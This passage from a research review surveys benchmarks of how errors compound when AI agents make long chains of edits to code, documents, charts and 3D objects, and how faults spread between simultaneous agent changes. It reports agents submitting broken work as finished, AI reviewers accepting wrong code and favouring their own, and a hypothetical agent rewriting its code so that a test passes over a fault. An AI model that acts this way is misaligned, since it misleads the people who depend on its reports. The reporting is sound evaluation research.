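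In the remaining cases, the agent's earlier work passed its tests. Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that this work had already solved and found that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This result agrees well with BOBA-Bench. The 68% probably overstates how often the newest agents would inherit a failure. Agents working on their own code had solved only 14 to 53% of the first tasks, depending on the system and model. The instructions also had a median of only 24 words, compared with 493 in BOBA-Bench.

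### Why agents don't notice

Agents usually submit once their own tests pass, but Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely lower the chance of a silent miss. They also had an AI model sort the failures by cause. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was that the agent broke behaviour unrelated to the request. In the building and office benchmarks, by contrast, agents more often got the requested work wrong. BOBA-Bench agents have more existing work to break, from up to 19 earlier requests, and the benchmark retests all of it.

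A second agent is little help as a reviewer. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests. Their average accuracy was 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more of them but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37 to 52% of other models'.

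Agents may do better in ordinary reviews, for two reasons. Every wrong implementation was code that an agent had submitted as finished, so the most obvious errors were probably already gone. The instructions may also leave open some details that the hidden tests check. When four models wrote tests from the instructions alone, 44 to 70% of their test suites rejected the developers' correct code. Those suites may be bad, or the instructions may allow several readings, in which case a reviewer can't reliably judge code against them. Language models wrote and audited the instructions, and no person has reviewed them yet.

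### One message from outside

Keeping everything else the same, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without saying why, and gave it one round to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and were clearly above zero for seven of them. Agents repaired 28 to 60% of newly failing tests after the message, compared with 8 to 30% during the next request when they got no message. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than a request on code that had never been wrong.

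The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, perhaps because an agent that knows only that something is wrong may change code that worked. Each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls.

More information helped more than extra attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, repeating the bare message after each failed repair raised the share of misses repaired from 30% after one round to 54–59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once repaired about as many as three rounds of the bare message. False alarms do little harm if they are rare. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points. A user who tries out each change before asking for the next can therefore help without knowing which line is wrong.

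### Longer maintenance

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agents information from the tests throughout. In each of its 100 tasks, the agents start from an old version of a Python project and work towards a later one, on average 71 commits and 233 days newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another agent carries them out.

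The measure of progress is the *normalised change*. Let n be the number of tests the current code passes, n₀ the number the original code passed, and n* the number the later version passes. Then

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

A score of 1 means that the agents' code passes as many tests as the later version, and −1 means that it passes none. Suppose the original code passes 80 tests and the later version passes 120. Code that passes 110 scores 30/40 = 0.75, and code that passes 60 scores −20/80 = −0.25. The score is a net figure, like the regression reduction used for multi-file bug fixes, so agents that make all 40 new tests pass but break 10 old ones also end at 110 and score 0.75.

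Chen and colleagues also report the share of tasks in which no round caused a regression. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. This is a demanding standard, since even a 7% chance of a regression per round would leave a 20-round task with less than a 25% chance of avoiding them all. They conclude that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. However, regressions became more frequent for only 12 of the 20 models and smaller for only 11, which could easily be chance. The models date from early 2026 or before.

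*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend each in three to eight stages, 196 in total. None of the 15 models tested completed every stage of any program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the new tests at 28.1% of stages, but passed both those and the tests from earlier stages at only 14.8%. In nearly half of the stages where its new work was correct, something from an earlier stage didn't work.

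Orlanski and colleagues also measure how the code's structure changes. They give each function a mass

mass = C × √L

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. *Erosion* is the share of the program's total mass in functions with C above 10. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each, they also have a total mass of 120, so erosion is 0.5. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the share of repetitive or wasteful lines rose in 75.5%. Prompts that asked for cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline.

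This seems to conflict with the finding that working agent code is as good a base as the developers' code, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't isolate whether eroded code makes the next stage harder. Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, predicted failure on the next task, and none clearly did. However, their sequences are short, and their agents started from a structure that developers had designed. The agents in BOBA-Bench also started from a structure designed by developers, and the gap between agent and developer code didn't grow steadily when measured after 4, 9 and 14 requests. Poor structure may hinder agents only after more changes, or only in programs that agents design themselves.

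### Documents, web pages and 3D objects

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, music notation and crystallography. They used pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A program scores how closely the content of the result matches the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Each test had ten of these pairs, or 20 edits.

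| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The three models in the table lost a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Most of the loss came from a few bad edits. For the three models, round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for 81 to 86% of the damage. Checking only a sample of edits could therefore miss a seriously damaging one.

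The damage slows over successive round trips, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. If every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended at 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56%, well below its actual 71.5%. One likely reason is that a model can't lose the same passage twice. The errors accumulate, but these results show no sign that a damaged document makes the next edit worse, as broken code does.

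Python files were the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the content. This is consistent with BOBA-Bench, because preserving a short program through a reversible edit is much easier than adding twenty features to a project.

Giving four GPT models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and argues that commercial systems can limit the damage with verification and specialised tools, but it includes no measurements of such systems. Newer models may also do better, since GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on the benchmark in 16 months.

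*MT-Web2Code* (2026) applies a control like SWE-Maintain's to web pages. Agents did about equally well at every turn when each turn started from a correct page, but quality fell substantially when they had to continue from their own previous page. In *ChartEditBench* (2026), every model's score fell over five rounds of edits to a chart. The charts' appearance declined most, while the models' ability to follow each instruction stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern if the edits remained locally correct while the chart as a whole got worse.

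The way a method makes edits also affects how much of the original design survives. *EditHero* (Yu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 457 chains of edits to 3D objects, such as giving a figurine a hat. Four methods regenerated the whole object at every step. They often missed the requested change and disturbed other parts, and their errors accumulated. Six language-model agents that edited the object through code all better preserved the parts that weren't meant to change, though each edit took minutes. *EditHero* scores the edited region and the rest of the object separately, because leaving the object unchanged scored better than all four regenerating methods on several whole-object measures.

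### Edits made at the same time

When several agents work at once, an error can also spread between edits that nobody has accepted yet. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. One agent rewrites part of a billing program and wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period, while another adds a function that counts the days in a period. When the second agent brings in the first one's change, its test fails, so it leaves out the last day too to make the test pass. The new function now counts 30 days in March, and undoing the first change doesn't correct it. Each agent satisfied the checks it could see, as did the agents that shared a budget.

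Russo models this spread like an epidemic. Two changes are in *contention* if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. Let q be the probability that a fault crosses from one such change to the other, and κ the average number of further changes that a fault can reach after crossing. The *branching ratio* is

R = qκ

or in words: the average number of new changes that each faulty change infects. If R is below 1, the fault dies out. If it is above 1, the fault can keep spreading. In the simplest version, a single fault ends up in 1/(1 − R) changes on average, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9.

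To calculate κ, let k be the number of changes that a given change contends with. Then

κ = (mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k

If ten changes form a ring, each sharing a file with its two neighbours, every k is 2 and κ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1. If instead one large change shares a file with each of nine small ones, which share no files with each other, the mean of k is lower, at 1.8, but κ = (9 − 1.8)/1.8 = 4, because a fault that reaches the large change can move on to eight others. In a large random network with the same mix of k values, faults would keep spreading once q exceeded 1/κ, or 25%.

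Russo calculated κ from 33,105 changes that coding agents submitted to 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. In 1,972 repositories, no changes were in contention. Russo could calculate the threshold 1/κ for 472 repositories, and the median was 56%. At that threshold, a fault would have to cross more than half of the links to keep spreading. But 13 busy repositories, which contained 42.5% of all changes, had thresholds below 5%. One company's coding agent wrote almost all the changes in those 13.

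Nobody has measured q. Russo tried to estimate it by replaying 20 pairs of real changes with a planted fault, but none gave a valid result, partly because a recorded change can't react to a fault as an agent would. So there is no evidence that any repository is above, or even near, its threshold.

The thresholds rest on strong assumptions. The model treats contention as a random network in which every link has the same q. It also ignores the order of events, although a closed change can't pick up a later fault. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 96% of the contention involved documentation and files that control automated testing, which may pass on faults less often than code does. Even if failures rose sharply with the number of simultaneous changes, overloaded reviewers could be the cause.

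The contention counts are useful without q. A team can use them to find files that most changes touch and split those files up, or to show a reviewer which other open changes touch the same files. Models of buildings would need a different count, because a whole building is often stored in one IFC file, and by Russo's definition any two simultaneous edits to it would be in contention. It would make more sense to count edits that share an object or a dependent, such as two wall moves that change the same room.
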